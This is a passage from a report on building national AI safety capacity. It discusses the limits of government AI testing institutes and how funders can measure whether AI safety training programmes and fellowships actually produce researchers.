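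The EU has an alternative to relying on developers' goodwill, because its AI Act lets the AI Office demand information from developers of general-purpose models, request access to the models and fine companies that refuse. Few countries have a market large enough to make such a law effective alone. Relying on goodwill also affects what testers publish. Wählisch notes that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to its next model, while the company can mention the government's tests in its own reports without disclosing the results.

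A change of government can do as much damage as a company's refusal, and the American centre is the clearest case. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has no permanent leader. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and former officials say that its staff now report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

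The British institute has survived two changes of prime minister, including one that brought a different party to power. Its earlier funding commitment ran until 2030, and the latest national budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services. Long commitments seem to help, though successive British governments have also agreed about their institute more than American ones have about theirs. A new institute can ask for a five-year budget, a legal right to publish and a director whose term doesn't end with the government's. None of these would stop a determined president, but each would make interference slower and more visible.

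The last common weakness is that nobody has to act on what an institute finds. The British institute can discover a dangerous ability in a model but can't make a company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. It does have political influence. In late November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks of advanced AI. He asked the institute to publish the letter, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to raise the subject at the G20. This happened because he was willing to listen, and another leader might have ignored the letter.

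Wählisch suggests that Germany decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action after a serious finding, when regulators must be involved and when the public should be told. Japan's July plan moves in this direction by calling for a mechanism to connect evaluation results to ministries' rules and operations. A smaller government could set out such rules on a single page, naming an official who must reply to each serious finding within, say, 30 days. That would also help with staffing, because good researchers are more likely to stay in a job where their results lead to something.

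## Judging whether it is working

After a few years, a ministry or foundation has to decide whether to keep funding a course, a senior researcher or an institute. The easiest things to count, such as students and events, are weak evidence that the country has more people who can do AI safety research. Better evidence, such as new supervisors, can take ten years to appear. A funder therefore needs different measures at different stages, and should choose them before the programme starts so that the results don't influence the choice.

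### What to count after one, three and ten years

| When | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | People who finish a course | Organisers can raise the number by admitting people who already know the material |
| One year, then every year | Paid safety research posts in the country | A new institute may fill its posts with people who already did this work at a university |
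| Three years | Papers whose first or last author works in the country | One visiting researcher may account for most of them |
| Three years | Tests, tools and findings that outsiders use | Citations may come from the group's friends, and useful advice to a regulator may earn none |
| Ten years | Supervisors who trained in the country and now have students there | The number will be so small that one departure changes it a lot |
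| Ten years | Groups still working two years after their first funder stopped paying | A group may survive by dropping safety research |

Most courses that publish completion rates, including ARENA and TARA, report high ones, so a high rate doesn't distinguish one course from another, though a low rate is a useful warning.

The number of paid posts is the best early measure, but a funder should also record how long each contract has left. Thirty-five one-year posts look better at the first count than 11 three-year posts, but all 35 may have ended by the second count.

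A country's paper count should be compared with the whole field's. Safety papers at the main machine learning conferences more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, so a country that only doubled its output in those years fell behind. Counting the different local people who have led a paper also helps, since that number doesn't rise when one professor has a productive year.

Outside use is harder to count, but the funder can easily check it by asking for the name of someone who used the work and then asking that person what they did differently because of it.

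The ten-year measures depend on finding people years after they finish. Generation, an organisation that trains people for jobs in 17 countries, gets survey answers from over 93% of its graduates in the first year, but only about 55% two to five years after the programme. Graduates without work are somewhat less likely to answer. A programme might have 100 alumni, 50 of them with research jobs. If 70% of those 50 answered a survey and 40% of the others did, 64% of the 55 answers would report a research job.

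Programmes can follow their alumni for many years. IIE's *Can You Measure Social Impact?* describes a ten-year study of alumni of the Ford Foundation's international fellowships. Follow-up is easier in a small country, where an organiser with 50 alumni can phone all of them once a year.

### What happens to fellowship alumni

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the largest collection of outcomes in the field. Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of them worked in AI safety.

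That number is probably too high. Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. The 647 include some people who were still on a fellowship. AI tools extracted some of the data, and Clay decided by eye who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high, and Clay describes it as a rough indication. The dataset mixes technical fellowships with governance and journalism ones, and Clay doesn't report how many people returned to their home countries.

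In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni, about 30 people, worked at a frontier company outside its safety teams. This is some of the only evidence on how often safety training leads to work that makes AI more capable, though it is imperfect because those people could include lawyers and security staff. A 2024 MATS survey produced a similar figure. One of its 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities, as did two more who replied too late to be included in the statistics, for a total of about 4%. One of those three was helping start-ups that hoped to improve safety, so even people's descriptions of their own work are debatable.

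In the same survey, 78% of respondents said they were doing alignment research, either in a job (49%) or independently (29%). Only 46% of alumni replied, so the share among all alumni could be from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

MATS has since surveyed 123 alumni and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound, because the most successful alumni are the most likely to answer. It omits this warning from its summer 2026 recruitment post, where it puts the share of alumni working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%. Clay's matching figure adds little support, since both figures come mainly from people who chose to be visible. Five months after an earlier MATS round, 61% of fellows worked full time on AI safety and another 22% did some related work, so the success rate could be 61% or 83%, depending on whether related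 work counts.

Other programmes publish less. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, examined what 17 of them report. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define the term. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants. After reading the audit, the organisers of ML4Good released their own assessment and said they would try to add such a comparison for their next group.

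Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* shows how much a programme's measured success can depend on who is counted. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor. Of 101 people in three online rounds, 21 who had published nothing before went on to publish something on AI or AI safety. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 8% of the total, who had plausibly changed direction.

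In a survey, by contrast, four of the 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal. If none of the other 225 alumni changed direction, the share of all alumni would be 1.6%. Arb estimated 5 to 10%, which puts the cost of each new researcher between $6,000 and $60,000, depending mostly on the camp's budget. The organisers commissioned the assessment, and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, but the results are less flattering than most of the field's figures.

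Arb adds that the value of a new researcher depends on who pays their salary after training. If a government or company does, the funder gets years of research for the price of the training. In a country without such employers, the same training only adds another applicant.

### What people credit for their careers

Funders have also asked people in the field how they got there, as Coefficient Giving did in 2020 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 329 people listed, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their careers. A university group appeared on 25% of the lists, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on 20%, and conferences for effective altruists on 12%. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding.

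This is useful for a country choosing what to try, since university groups are cheap and hardly any respondents would list one that hadn't mattered to them. But the surveys can't show what would have happened without the groups. All the respondents either already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Eighty-two of them named a university group, but those groups may have reached 1,000 students or 20,000, and the survey leaves out nearly all the students who lost interest after a couple of meetings.

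Asking members whether a group influenced them can't separate people the group changed from people who joined because they were already interested. Suppose a group has 100 members, of whom ten would have entered the field anyway and one entered because of the group. All 11 might remember the group as an important influence, and a funder who took their answers at face value would overstate its effect by a factor of 11.

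The choice of respondents is a further problem. Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, ran the 2020 survey by invitation and mostly invited people whom it or its advisers had picked. It expected to have missed many people who were doing valuable work. A researcher in Nairobi whom nobody in California had heard of would not have received an invitation. The results also depended on how the foundation asked respondents what had been important.

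Adding up several programmes' claims makes matters worse, because it can count the same researcher more than once. If a university group, a course and a fellowship each spend $20,000 on the same student and each reports one new researcher, the reports will add up to three researchers at $20,000 each, when the country has one who cost $60,000.

### Finding out what a programme changed

The cheapest way to learn what a programme changed is to compare people it barely accepted with people it barely rejected, as already suggested for tracking capability work. Most programmes already have the scores and email addresses they need. Thomas-Walters suggests checking eighteen months later who works full time on AI safety, mostly from public profiles, so that the result doesn't depend on survey responses. Programmes should ask for permission on the application form, since applicants supplied their details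 for another purpose. They should also publish their definition of success before anyone looks at the data.

The comparison works only if people near the admission cutoff are similar, and MATS's data suggest they are. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and it made about 120 offers and waitlisted 63 people. MATS (2026) found that in earlier rounds, all the information in the applications combined explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

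Economists use this design with much larger samples. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) compares applicants just above and just below the admission cut-offs at all 35 public universities in Texas. Those who just got in were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more.

Organisers close to the AI safety field have tried a rougher comparison. Future Academy, a six-month course on high-impact careers that ended in 2023, surveyed the 30 best applicants it had rejected, and 14 replied in return for a $20 voucher. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92% of the fellows said they had changed their career plans in a way that would do more good, but so did 71% of the rejected applicants who replied. This suggests that the course was not responsible for all the changes the fellows reported.

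The organisers also scored everyone's expected contribution, and the rejected group's total was 40% below the fellows'. However, the fellows' total covers the 25 people who started the course, while the organisers scaled the rejected group up to 21, so the gap per person is about 30%. That gap also depends on very few people. Two of the 14 rejected applicants received the top score, and if one more had, the gap would have been under 10%. Impact Academy acknowledges that the groups were small and that its own staff did the scoring.

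A national fellowship would face the same difficulty. Suppose it has 20 places, and reviewers can't reliably tell the last eight applicants they accept from the first eight they reject. Eighteen months later, four of those eight fellows and two of the eight rejected applicants have paid research jobs. The fellows' rate is twice as high, but if chance alone decided which six of the 16 got jobs, a gap at least this large in the fellows' favour would still appear about 30% of the time.

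A study needs about 55 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 25%, at the usual standard of statistical significance. This fellowship would take seven years to recruit that many. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, the study would need about 385 people in each group, which would take 48 years.

If seven similar fellowships pooled their records, they could detect the larger difference with one year of applicants and the smaller one with seven years. MATS could nearly do this alone, but its mentors rank applicants separately, so no single cutoff separates those accepted from those rejected.

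Rejected applicants also try again, which makes the comparison less clear. About 26% of applicants in MATS's 2026 round had applied before. If a quarter of the rejected group later got the same benefit elsewhere, a 25-point difference would measure as about 19 points, and the study would need almost twice as many people to detect it.

Drawing lots among near-equal applicants would give stronger evidence than comparing past applicants, because chance rather than ability would decide who got in. A programme could tell everyone in advance that it will fill its first 12 places as usual and draw lots among the next 16 applicants for the last eight. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, opposes lotteries there. He argues that its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the field has too little time to accept weaker ones for the sake of a study. Comparing past applicants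 avoids both problems, and a new country's fellowship may have more freedom than MATS to use a lottery if it pays its mentors.

An organiser of ML4Good also objected, in the discussion of the audit, that most of a programme's value may come from its best three participants, who are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest people would probably have entered the field anyway, so a programme may make more difference to people near the cutoff. Strong people seem more likely to enter the field unaided in London than in countries with few other routes into research. The study of Olympiad contestants suggests that in poor countries even the most talented can be lost without help. A country should therefore also ask its strongest alumni what other offers they had at the time.

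Organisers can also test a programme by comparing cities that start at different times. If a bootcamp opens in six cities this year and six more next year, they can see whether paid safety work grows faster in the early cities before the others catch up. TARA's organisers prefer cities with the most and strongest applicants, which would make the early group look better whatever the effect of the teaching. They could instead draw lots for the starting order among cities of similar strength. With few cities, luck could still mislead them. With two early cities and two late ones, there are only six ways to draw the lots, so both early cities would outperform both late ones one time in six by luck alone. With three of each, this would happen one time in 20.

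None of these methods shows whether someone equally good would have filled the job anyway. Thomas-Walters proposes asking employers, at the time of hiring, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. In a country with few posts, another local graduate might otherwise have got the job, in which case more training won't add a researcher.

### Signs of failure

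| After | Concentration | Broad training |
|---|---|---|
| One year | No senior researcher has agreed to come, or the one who did is rarely there | Most participants were already on their way into the field |
| Three years | Only the founder has led a paper or won a grant | Alumni move from course to course while the number of paid local posts stays the same |
| Ten years | Nobody who trained in the group supervises students in the country | Foreign mentors still do nearly all the supervision |

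Going from one programme to another isn't always a bad sign. In Clay's data, 11% of alumni did another fellowship afterwards, and one reader pointed out that some people need six months rather than three to change careers. A second fellowship is a warning sign when it is the only income on offer.

Some warning signs apply to both strategies. If the same few people fill the courses, posts and committees year after year, the country is probably not adding capacity. Dependence on a single foreign donor is another warning sign.

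### When to stop

The funder of a training programme can set a numerical rule for stopping it. The earlier budget example assumed that one trainee in ten would become good enough for a research group to hire, and that the plan would be in trouble if the true rate were one in 50. With 24 trainees a year, the funder could ask an outside research leader to assess everyone a year after the second group finishes, and stop if no more than one of the 48 has reached that level. This rule would wrongly end a programme with a rate of one in ten only 4% of the time, and would end one with a rate of one in 50 about 75% of the time. Stopping only if nobody had reached that level would end the weaker programme just 38% of the time.

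Concentrating funding on a flagship involves too few people for a rule like this, so deadlines are more useful. If no senior researcher has accepted a post after 18 months of searching, the funder could spend the money on joint appointments or on a local professor willing to change topic. If the founder is still the only supervisor after five years, the funder should stop paying for the flagship and offer the junior researchers posts elsewhere. These deadlines are judgements, and a country where visas take a year would need longer ones.

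An institute that tests AI for the government needs a different measure of success, since it may be useful even if it trains nobody. The ministry could ask how many decisions the institute's findings changed in the past two years. If there were none, better staff are unlikely to help until someone has a duty to respond to the findings.

The funder should write down these rules at the start and let someone who doesn't run the programme make the decision. That person should also look for unplanned results, because some of the best ones, such as Masakhane, appear late.

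Ending a programme badly can also destroy what it has built, because researchers may start to leave as soon as their pay is in doubt. A funder that decides to stop should therefore give at least a year's notice, pay for students to finish, and let a university take over the alumni records. The records cost little to keep, and without them the next organiser will have to find the alumni again, as may happen in Brazil now that Condor Camp has closed.
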